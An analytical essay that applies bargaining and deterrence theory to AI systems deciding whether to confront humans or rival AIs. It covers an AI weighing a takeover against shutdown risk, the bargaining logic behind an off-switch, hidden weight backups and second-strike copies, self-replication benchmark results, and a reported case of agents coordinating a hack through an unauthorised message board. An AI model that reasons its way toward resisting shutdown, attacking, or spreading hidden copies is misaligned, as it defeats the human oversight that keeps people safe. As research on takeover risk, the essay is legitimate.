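Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AI deciding whether to seize control from humans. The AI earns a reward r at every time step while it runs. At each step humans shut it down for good with probability p. It values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient. It can also *confront* the humans, which means paying a one-off cost C, giving up one step's reward, and then running forever with no risk of shutdown. The two choices are worth:

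- Cooperating: r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))
- Confronting: γr ÷ (1 − γ) − C

Suppose r is 1. If γ is 0.99 and humans shut the AI down with a 1 percent chance per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI attacks if C is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps of reward. If γ is 0.9 and the chance of shutdown is 10 percent per step, it attacks only if C is below about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, the AI doesn't attack even when the chance of shutdown is 50 percent per step and C is 0, because it cares too little about the future to give up one step's reward.

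Saklakov then lets the humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down preemptively. If the AI gains by confronting humans who trust it, or merely breaks even, he concludes that there is no stable peace. The humans foresee the betrayal and strike first, or the AI does. If confronting would make the AI worse off, peace can be an equilibrium. (The break-even case is overstated. An AI that gains nothing by attacking has no reason to attack, so peace is still technically an equilibrium there, though a shaky one.)

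The AI's gain from confronting is First minus Peace, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, but it has a different source. Saklakov keeps p fixed even when the humans choose to trust the AI. If trust meant that they would never shut it down, p would be zero, and the AI would lose C plus one step's reward by confronting and gain nothing. So Salib and Goldstein's AI may attack to get the humans' resources, while Saklakov's attacks only because it might otherwise be switched off. If p responded to trust, his model would be a trust game.

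The trust would have to be very reliable, however. If γ is 0.99 and attacking loses the AI 10 steps of reward, the AI attacks once its chance of shutdown is above about 1 in 800 per step, or roughly 12 percent over the 100 or so steps that it looks ahead. A human promise with that much chance of lapsing wouldn't be enough.

Saklakov also assumes that an attack always succeeds, which makes attacking look better than it is. If a failed attack ends in permanent shutdown, then with γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, even an attack with no other downside is not worthwhile when its chance of failure is above about 49 percent.

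### Two AI systems

Saklakov conjectures that one AI system with a reason to seize power could be enough to destabilise all the others, but he proves no theorems about several systems. His model can be applied to a pair of systems by treating p as the chance that the rival attacks. Each system's p then depends on what the other decides. If both expect peace, each faces only the basic risk of attack from the other. Each system may also be able to lower p by protecting itself instead of attacking, for example by storing copies where the rival can't reach them. The model leaves out this option.

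Salib and Goldstein's assumptions change more, most clearly the legal one. When one AI system attacks another, the law doesn't protect either of them directly, but it does protect the companies that own them. Humans might shut down an attacker that damaged somebody else's data centre, and this would lower First for both systems even if neither could retaliate itself. If the authorities favoured one system, or only one could hide its attacks, the protection would be one-sided again.

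Similar AI systems may also have more to gain from each other's defeat and less to gain from peace. Both need computers, and the winner could use most of those it captured to run more copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein's hopes for trade between humans and AI depend on the two being good at different things. Two systems with nearly the same abilities may gain much less from trade.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict that is harmful to humans may not be harmful by the AI systems' own standards. A war that ruined cities but spared data centres might lower First for humans but hardly lower it for the systems fighting the war.

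Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the leading AI system weigh up whether to attack. It compares three outcomes: victory, a failed attack that leaves both systems standing, and not attacking. They expect victory to be much the best and failure to be a little worse than not attacking. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of victory is above

**(Peace − Failure) ÷ (Victory − Failure)**

Suppose Victory is worth 5,000 and Peace 3,000, as in Salib and Goldstein's numbers. If failure only means a hostile standoff worth 2,500, the leader needs a 20 percent chance of victory for striking first to be as good as peace. If failure means destruction and a payoff of 0, the leader needs a 60 percent chance.

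A system with a large lead could easily have the higher chance of victory needed to justify striking first without fear. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the leader is probably months ahead and thinks an attack would take days, so it puts its chance of victory at 92 percent or more. Failure would need a value of −20,000, far worse than being destroyed, to deter it. The penalties they recommend for failed attacks are therefore more useful between close rivals than against a clear leader.

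They also find that uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. If the same system thought it had only an even chance of being ahead and no chance of winning from behind, it would put its chance of victory at about 46 percent. Having more rivals also makes an attack less attractive if the attacker has to defeat all of them. With an independent 92 percent chance against each of seven rivals, it would beat them all only about 56 percent of the time. Both figures are below the 60 percent chance of victory it needs for an attack to be worthwhile when failure means destruction.

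The systems' goals may matter more than any of this, because they determine what Peace is worth. A system that wants as much of something as possible, or wants control for its own sake, might value sharing the world with a rival at only 1,500. Retaliation that cut First to 2,500 would no longer deter it, and the chance of ruinous retaliation would have to be above 70 percent, instead of 40, to do so. If Peace were worth less than 1,000, the system would prefer even a mutual attack to coexistence, and only making war worse for it or peace better could deter it.

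A system whose goals are easy to satisfy has much less to gain from conquest, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend building systems with bounded goals. Suppose such a system gets 4,800 from peace and 4,700 from a successful attack, because it would have nearly everything it wanted either way. This is a trust game, but the critical risk is only 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9 percent. Attacking a peaceful rival would leave the system only 100 worse off, so a slight fear of being attacked is enough to make it strike. If an even chance of ruinous retaliation halved the value of attacking to 2,350, the critical risk would rise to about 71 percent.

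## Why a deal that both sides prefer to war can still fail

In the games so far, Peace was a fixed number, but two rivals could change it by bargaining. If an AI system is thinking of attacking because it has too few computers, its rival could offer it more. War destroys things the two could have shared, so some offer should leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), worked out when such an offer exists and why two rational sides might fight anyway.

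### The range of possible deals

Sides A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize, so it is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Every share between those limits is better than war for both sides. This range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

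In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting.

The losses from fighting matter relative to what the winner gains. If two systems have little use for each other's computers, these losses are relatively high even if a war would do little damage.

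The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize finely and that they don't like gambling. An AI system that needed most of the world's computers to reach its goal might break both assumptions, because half of them would be worth almost nothing to it. Fearon replies that the sides can trade one issue for another, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two AI systems could draw lots at the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser of the draw could still decide to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a prize nobody can divide is a case of a *commitment problem* rather than a separate cause of war. In a commitment problem, a good deal exists but one side can't trust the other to keep it.

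### When striking first is worth too much

The advantage of a surprise attack can create a commitment problem on its own. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. In many other situations, people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise the next time, but here the victim would be dead.

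The bargaining model shows how large the advantage of surprise has to be. Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and s its chance if B strikes first. A keeps to a deal only if its share is at least f − a. B wins with probability 1 − s if it strikes first, so it needs at least 1 − s − b for itself, which leaves A with no more than s + b. No share satisfies both sides if

**f − s > a + b**

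In words, no deal holds if the gain in winning chances from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. B then wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.3 if A does, so striking first rather than second raises either side's chance of winning by 0.3.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that A accepts | Least that B accepts | Deals that hold |
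|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none, since 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A's share is between 0.5 and 0.6 |

When war costs each side 0.1, some deals are still better than war for both, because they can't both strike first. If they attacked simultaneously and A won with probability 0.55, A would expect 0.45 and B 0.35, so both would prefer an equal split of 0.5 each. But A could get 0.6 from a surprise attack, so the split wouldn't hold.

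The same reasoning applies to Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, in which the world is worth 6,000 and a successful attacker gets 5,000. Each player would need 5,000 to stay peaceful, so no division of the 6,000 would satisfy both.

Even a deal that holds may be fragile. When war costs each side 0.2 and A's share is 0.55, each side gets only 0.05 more from peace than from a surprise attack. If A would have a 0.55 chance of winning after a simultaneous attack, each side's critical risk is 25 percent, meaning that it does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to attack. Reciprocal fear could therefore still break the deal.

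Fearon's condition depends on how much the odds of winning change with who attacks first. Weapons that only make wars more decisive may widen the range of deals both sides prefer to war, because a side that cares most about survival fears war more when total victory and total defeat both become more likely. A war in which the losing AI system is deleted is as decisive as possible, and this alone might make both systems more cautious. But the threat of deletion becomes a reason to attack if the system that moves first is much more likely to win.

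Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 thought going first mattered a great deal, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. Fearon thinks such advantages usually make war more likely by shrinking the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome. Two AI systems might not have a past period of peace with the same weapons, because one could have acquired a new method of attack only weeks before the crisis.

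### When one side is losing ground

Even when surprise gives no advantage, a side may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a side would win a war with probability 0.8 now but only 0.2 later. Each of two periods has a prize worth 1, and whoever wins a war now takes both prizes. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1.

- War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the declining side.
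- Peace is worth at most 1.3. The rival can't offer more than the whole first prize, which is 1. In the second period the rival could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it won't accept less, and this leaves at most 0.3.

The declining side therefore attacks, although both sides would prefer a peace in which it kept 0.8 of the prize in both periods. That split would give it 1.6 in total and the rival 0.4, more than the 0.3 the rival expects from a war now. But the rival can't be trusted to accept 0.2 in the second period, when it could get 0.7 by fighting.

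Neither side in this example is hiding anything or misjudging the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. The rival therefore can't solve the problem by proving that it has no wish to attack.

Fearon's own model has no final period. The rising side proposes a division each time, and the declining side accepts it or fights. A prize one period later is worth a fraction γ of the same prize now. The declining side attacks at once if

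**γ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − γ)²**

where p₁ is the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance from the next period on, and c is what war costs the declining side. If γ is 0.9 and the rising side's chance is about to grow from 0.5 to 0.6, the declining side attacks unless war would cost it at least as much as the whole prize for four periods. If the chance grows only to 0.55, there is no preventive attack at any cost, because the rising side can make up for its later gains by giving away the whole prize now.

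A side that expects its rival to grow stronger has more reason to attack now if it is patient. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55 is enough to cause an attack, unless war costs at least nine times what the prize is worth per period. A patient side gives more weight to its future losses, so a generous payment today makes up for less of them. The AI systems with the most lasting goals may therefore be the hardest to reassure.

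Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to humans and AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects the balance of power to shift towards AI because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may start to improve themselves. The sudden jumps may be especially dangerous, since rational sides may still be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift, as Fearon argued in later work that Goldstein cites. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or negotiate.

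Growth between two AI systems is dangerous only if it is uneven. If both improve at the same pace, each one's chance of winning a war may stay the same. If they take turns pulling ahead, each may have less reason to attack, because it expects to catch up again. The danger is greatest when one system expects its rival to pull ahead permanently, for instance because the rival has begun to improve itself. The leader may also have a motive to attack preventively if its rivals are close to finishing their defences, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

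A system that expects its developer to replace it faces the steepest decline in its chance of winning a war. Suppose that chance falls to zero after the replacement, and the prizes and costs are the same as in the two-period example. The best peace the system can get is worth 1.1, which is the whole first prize plus 0.1 later. War is worth twice its present chance of winning, minus 0.1. It therefore attacks only if its present chance is above 60 percent, and the developer could keep a weaker system from attacking by giving it enough of the first prize before replacing it.

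However, an advance payment is useless to a system that cares only about what happens after its replacement. The first prize is then worth nothing to it, so it attacks if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. A system that wants to finish a task or enjoy some resource before it is replaced would be much easier to satisfy. The AI in Saklakov's model can only cooperate or confront. Payment gives the humans another option, provided they can give the AI something it wants before it is replaced.

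Some deals are hard to strike because the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to hand some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Goldstein sees two similar disputes between humans and AI, over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

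The off-switch is probably the harder problem. Fearon notes that a dispute over a source of power leads to war only if the sides can't transfer it in small steps, so that even the smallest concession abruptly changes the odds of winning. The sides could limit self-improvement or divide computers gradually, checking at each step that the other had complied, but a working off-switch gives its holder nearly all the power at once. Two AI systems would face the same difficulty if one demanded the ability to shut the other down.

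### Misjudged odds and missing limits

The argument so far assumes that both sides agree about who would win. If they disagree, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. If both people dividing Fearon's $100 are sure they will win the fight, each values fighting at $80, and no split gives both of them that much.

Fearon doesn't think that disagreement about who would win explains war by itself. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from things that only one of them knows. Both could gain by sharing that information, but each also has reasons to lie or keep it secret. A weak side wants to look strong to get a better deal, and a strong side may need to hide how it plans to win. In his model, an announcement that carries no penalty doesn't change the risk of war. A side would always announce whatever brought it the mildest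 demand, so its rival learns nothing.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance if Japan attacked immediately. Japan couldn't explain its estimate to the Russians without weakening its plan. An AI system could be in a similar position if it found a flaw in its rival's defences. To prove its strength, it would have to reveal the flaw, and the rival could then repair it.

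Goldstein thinks that AI and humans are unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and it's hard to predict how an AI system will pursue its goals. These difficulties might leave both sides equally uncertain but still in agreement, so Goldstein also gives reasons why their estimates would differ. The two sides may analyse evidence in different ways, and people who see AI as a docile tool may assume that humans can't lose.

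This part of his argument is weaker for two AI systems. They may analyse evidence in similar ways, particularly if they come from the same model, and neither is likely to think of the other as a docile tool. But each would still know far more about its own abilities than about its rival's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might also misjudge a confrontation because it doesn't know its rival has already secretly broken into its computer systems. For an AI system, which consists entirely of software, such a break-in could decide the war.

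Clifton and colleagues argue that even very capable AI systems might not avoid *costly conflict*, which they define as conflict that leaves every party worse off than some other outcome would have. Intelligence helps a system find a good deal, and it may help two systems agree about the odds of winning. But it doesn't give a system that will be stronger next year a reason to keep a promise it made this year.

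If a war begins, the sides may still agree to limit it. Goldstein treats this as a trust game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. To keep the war limited, the sides need to settle on the same limits, perhaps without talking.

Schelling thought two sides could settle on limits to a conflict by using *focal points*, options that stand out to both of them. Armies have stopped at rivers and coastlines, and have treated nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons. Goldstein worries that AI and humans have few focal points in common. AI systems may have no territory and no civilians, so a promise to spare civilians would protect only one side. Their data centres may also be inside human cities, which would make it hard to attack them without killing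 people.

Two AI systems would be much more alike. Both would have running copies, stored backups and computers, so they could adopt a rule such as never deleting the other's last backup. Each could expect the other to understand the rule and to need the same protection. But such limits help only if the attacker wants something less than its rival's permanent defeat.

### States racing to build AI

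Writers on international relations have focused more on preventive attacks between governments than between AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that if the rival lost control of the AI, every state would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate the others.

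Hendrycks and colleagues think the expectation of sabotage will deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The sabotage could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and finally to bombing it. They argue that protecting a project isn't practical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

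In Fearon's terms, the rising state can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so under MAIM its rivals threaten to sabotage its AI project before it becomes strong. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that everyone can see has happened, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so the saboteur needs to know how close the project is to success and have a way to stop it.

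Critics doubt that states could credibly threaten to attack a rival's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. The credibility of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends largely on how much lasting damage a cyberattack could do, which Rendall and colleagues consider unclear.

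Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a harmless activity. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack to prevent it. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a conflict to start.

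In Fearon's model, a government that expects no large shift in power has no preventive motive, even if it is wrong, so beliefs about AI can affect the risk of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the paper's later version, took it to mean that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A warning that persuades governments to be careful about AI may therefore also persuade them to attack.

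In the race between states modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prospect of disaster doesn't slow either side. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. There is an even chance that the winner's AI escapes control, which wipes out the prize and leaves each side with a loss of 500. Coming first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200, and coming second is worth −250. Each side therefore races, although both would have had 0 if nobody had built the AI. If the loss were 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −450 and −500, and coming first would still be better by 50. Both sides suffer the same loss whoever wins, so its size doesn't change the advantage of coming first.

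The paper calls the conditions under which rational sides race towards an expected loss the *suicide region*, and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse. This result depends on what each side expects of the other. The paper contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of going first. Their model covers the decision to start racing, when one side's restraint may still encourage the other's. In the suicide-region model, the race has already started and each side assumes that its rival will go ahead regardless. One of the paper's proposed remedies is for the winner to share the prize, but Fearon's problem arises again because nobody can make a winner that dominates the world keep its promise.

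Other proposals aim to make a rival's progress less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the bargaining model, this would reduce the size of the power shift. Rendall and colleagues summarise Fearon's contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) as arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state that loses the AI race keeps its most important means of defence and has much less reason to attack a rival that is pulling ahead.

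One reason to be cautious about applying the debate over states to AI systems is that two AI systems may not have anything comparable to fall back on. Another is that a state survives the sabotage of its data centre and can rebuild, retaliate and remember, so the threat of sabotage can work repeatedly. An attack by one AI system on another is meant to be permanent, so the loser can't punish the winner later.

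AI systems may also find it harder to see a shift in power coming. A government can use satellite images to find a rival's data centres and track their growth. An AI system might become stronger by rewriting its software or copying itself onto computers around the world, and its rival might notice too late to attack, or might attack because it wrongly suspected that this was happening. Pausing may also affect the two differently. A state that pauses its AI project gives up some power but lowers its risk of losing control of its own AI. An AI system that stops improving itself may simply fall behind, although it might welcome a pause if it feared that its improved version would have different goals.

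AI systems could have one advantage over states, though, because humans could enforce deals between them. Fearon's commitment problems arise because no one stands above the two sides to enforce a deal. Today's AI systems run on computers that companies own, under laws that courts can enforce. Humans could therefore hold a stronger system to a promise it made when it was weaker, but only while humans remain stronger than that system. Rendall and colleagues argue that humans may be able to stop a misaligned AI only before it becomes superintelligent, and warn that humans and AI could therefore each have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. An AI system would then have to consider the chance that the humans enforcing its deal might attack it.

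## What a secure second strike requires of an AI system

Even when nobody can enforce a deal, two rivals may leave each other alone because each expects the other to hit back. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter explained why owning nuclear weapons doesn't guarantee that a country can hit back.

The journalist Richard Rovere claimed that attacking the United States would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. He put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million, even if the Air Force spread them over ten sites in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit.

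### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter stressed that a retaliating force must clear all six of the hurdles he listed. Weapons that do well at one often do badly at another. For example, he expected missile submarines to be hard to find but also hard to send orders to, because the enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy communication centres. Their missiles would be too small to carry many decoys past enemy defences, and too light and inaccurate to destroy well-sheltered targets.

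Each hurdle has a rough counterpart for an AI system:

| What a nuclear force must do | What an AI system must do |
|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents | Keep reserve copies for a long time at a bearable cost, without any of them attacking by mistake |
| Survive the enemy's attack | Keep some copies from deletion or retraining |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | Decide and coordinate among the surviving copies |
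| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Have computers, power and a network connection |
| Get past fighters and missile defences | Get past the rival's computer security |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | Damage something the rival values and can't restore |

Wohlstetter had one enemy in mind, so his list of requirements for a second strike doesn't include identifying the attacker. An AI system with several rivals would have to do that too.

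If a system has an independent 90 percent chance of clearing each of the six hurdles, it retaliates successfully only about 53 percent of the time, because the chances multiply.

Copies of one model may find it easier to decide together than submarine crews do, because each can predict the others' choice from its own if they all have the same information. Current AI agents can also organise themselves without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days. But a rival that planned its attack well would first delete any message board the copies relied on.

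A system could avoid the problem by letting every copy retaliate on its own authority. But Wohlstetter worried that this kind of decentralised control makes peacetime accidents more likely.

### Surviving without being able to retaliate

A model's *weights* are the numbers that its training produced, stored in a file that does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable computers. If an attacker deletes every running copy of a system but misses one such file on a disconnected drive, the system has survived in a sense, because someone might restart it one day. But the file can't hurt the attacker, so the prospect of missing it wouldn't have discouraged the attack.

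A hidden backup file gives its owner less reason to strike first out of fear, but only retaliation makes a successful attack worth less to the rival.

An AI agent can survive without being able to act. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source program and rely on a language model run by someone else. Such an agent can copy itself far more easily than a leading model can copy its weights. But it depends more on outside resources, and the company that runs the language model, for example, could cut it off.

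A surviving copy that could retaliate might prefer not to. A submarine gives away its position when it fires its missiles, but by then its country has already suffered the attack. The last copy of an AI system, by contrast, may be the only remaining hope for the system's goals. Retaliating would reveal that it exists, while staying hidden might let it rebuild. A rival that understands this has less to fear from survivors. The system could make its threat more believable by setting up an automatic response in advance, but that response could go off by mistake.

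### Twenty copies and one flaw

Suppose an AI system keeps 20 copies of itself in different places, and a rival's attack finds and destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The attack destroys all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so at least one copy survives with probability of about 0.88.

Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that a single flaw lets the rival reach every copy. At least one copy then survives with probability 0.7 × 0.88, or about 0.61. Adding more copies helps much less than it seems to:

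| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | The same, with a 30% chance of a shared flaw | Chance that at least five survive | The same, with a 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 | more than 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

If retaliation takes five copies working together, 20 copies are nearly useless, even though at least one will probably survive. A hundred copies solve this problem, but no number of copies can raise the chance of survival above 0.70 while the shared flaw remains.

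Copies of an AI system have the same weights, so a message that tricks one will probably trick the others. They may also share an operating system, a program that runs the model, and a hosting company whose staff could switch them all off. Submarines of one class share a design too, and a new way of tracking them might expose the whole fleet, but the enemy would still have to find and sink each one in a different part of the ocean at about the same time. An attacker who can break into one copy of an AI system may be able to break into the next within seconds.

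Wohlstetter pointed out that once bombers are far enough apart that one bomb can't destroy two, spreading them across oceans adds little protection. Distance protects software even less. Copies on three continents are no safer than copies in one building if an attacker can reach them all through the same flaw.

Varying the copies helps more than placing them farther apart. If the system divides its 20 copies into two groups that run on different software, and each group has an independent 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one copy survives rises from 0.61 to 0.70. With 100 copies, it rises from 0.70 to 0.91. Varying the software around the weights is safer than varying the weights themselves. Copies with different weights might not all fall for the same trick, but their goals might also differ, and then they would no longer be one party.

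The 0.61 is also only the defender's estimate. Before attacking, the rival may know whether it has found a shared flaw. If it has, it expects to leave no survivors and nothing deters it; otherwise, it faces the original 0.88 chance of leaving a survivor. Wohlstetter warned against the same mistake when he wrote, "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." Some commentators had taken comfort from how little Washington knew about Soviet missiles, but the Soviets would know more about their own missiles and could choose when to attack.

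The shared flaw can decide whether deterrence works. In Salib and Goldstein's game, attacking is better than peace unless the chance of ruinous retaliation is above 40 percent. Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the other five hurdles. The shared flaw then lowers its overall chance of retaliating from about 52 percent, with independent copies, to about 36 percent, so a rival does better by attacking.

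### Whether models can copy themselves and keep running

The closest evidence on whether an AI system could survive an attack comes from tests of *self-replication*, in which a model has to set up a working copy of an AI model on another computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models on simplified versions of this task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

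AISI also has a benchmark called RepliBench, which splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The best of seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine with the hardest versions of the tasks. AISI found that the models were good at renting computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up robust copies, both of which matter a great deal to a system that has to keep its reserves running. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models on replication tasks in a controlled environment, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairings.

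Palisade Research, an AI safety group, went further and tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered a request, and excluded runs in which the model refused the task.

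| Model | Released | What it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | another model | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | another model | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | another model | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | another model | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | another model | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | itself | 33% |

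The Claude and GPT models copied a freely downloadable Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Their results therefore measure how well they can set up a copy. To preserve itself this way, a system would first have to obtain its own weights. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the one with the highest success rate is small enough to run on a single specialised chip.

The new copies could also continue the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. But in a separate series of tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first step to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third.

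Air and colleagues acknowledge that their servers had none of the defences a real company might have, and that they told the models where the target was. They expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A second strike would also require a copy to stay hidden for months from a capable rival that is looking for it. Answering one request shows only that a copy can start, and the experiment ended after the third new copy was running, so it provides little evidence about whether copies could stay hidden.

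The most recent results concern smaller models and cheaper machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models at Anthropic on household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in its weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, these tests left out some of the security steps. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026.

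*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is a more cautious review of the evidence. It rated the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. However, it only considered models released up to mid-2025, and Palisade's success rates rose steeply after that. The remaining doubt is whether the results would carry over from artificial tests to the real world, and AISI likewise found replication skills improving only in "controlled, simplified environments". The tests make it fairly likely that a capable AI system could create spare copies of some model, but they are much weaker evidence that the copies would survive a determined attack.

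### Dependence on data centres

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, has warned that a rogue AI may soon be able to copy itself onto thousands of computers, where no one could shut it down (quoted in Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). If he is right, the copies would survive a first strike, but to retaliate they would also need enough computing power to harm a rival that may still have its own data centres.

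Wohlstetter described a similar problem with concentrating bombers. A squadron and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing about 16 million dollars could destroy them if they were unprotected. Allowing for missiles that missed or failed, the attacker would spend about a tenth of what the defender lost. A data centre that runs thousands of copies of an AI system is an equally tempting target, since it is hard to hide and depends on power and cooling.

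The system could spread out instead, but running many copies is expensive. Air and colleagues estimate that the single chip their smaller models need rents for one to two dollars an hour, so running 20 such copies all year would cost about $175,000 to $350,000. Their largest model needs two more powerful chips, which rent for five to eight dollars an hour in total, and the most capable models may need far more. Storing the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, since the largest model's file is about 119 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. An AI system can therefore afford many stored copies but far fewer running ones, and the stored copies need computers to run on before they can do anything.

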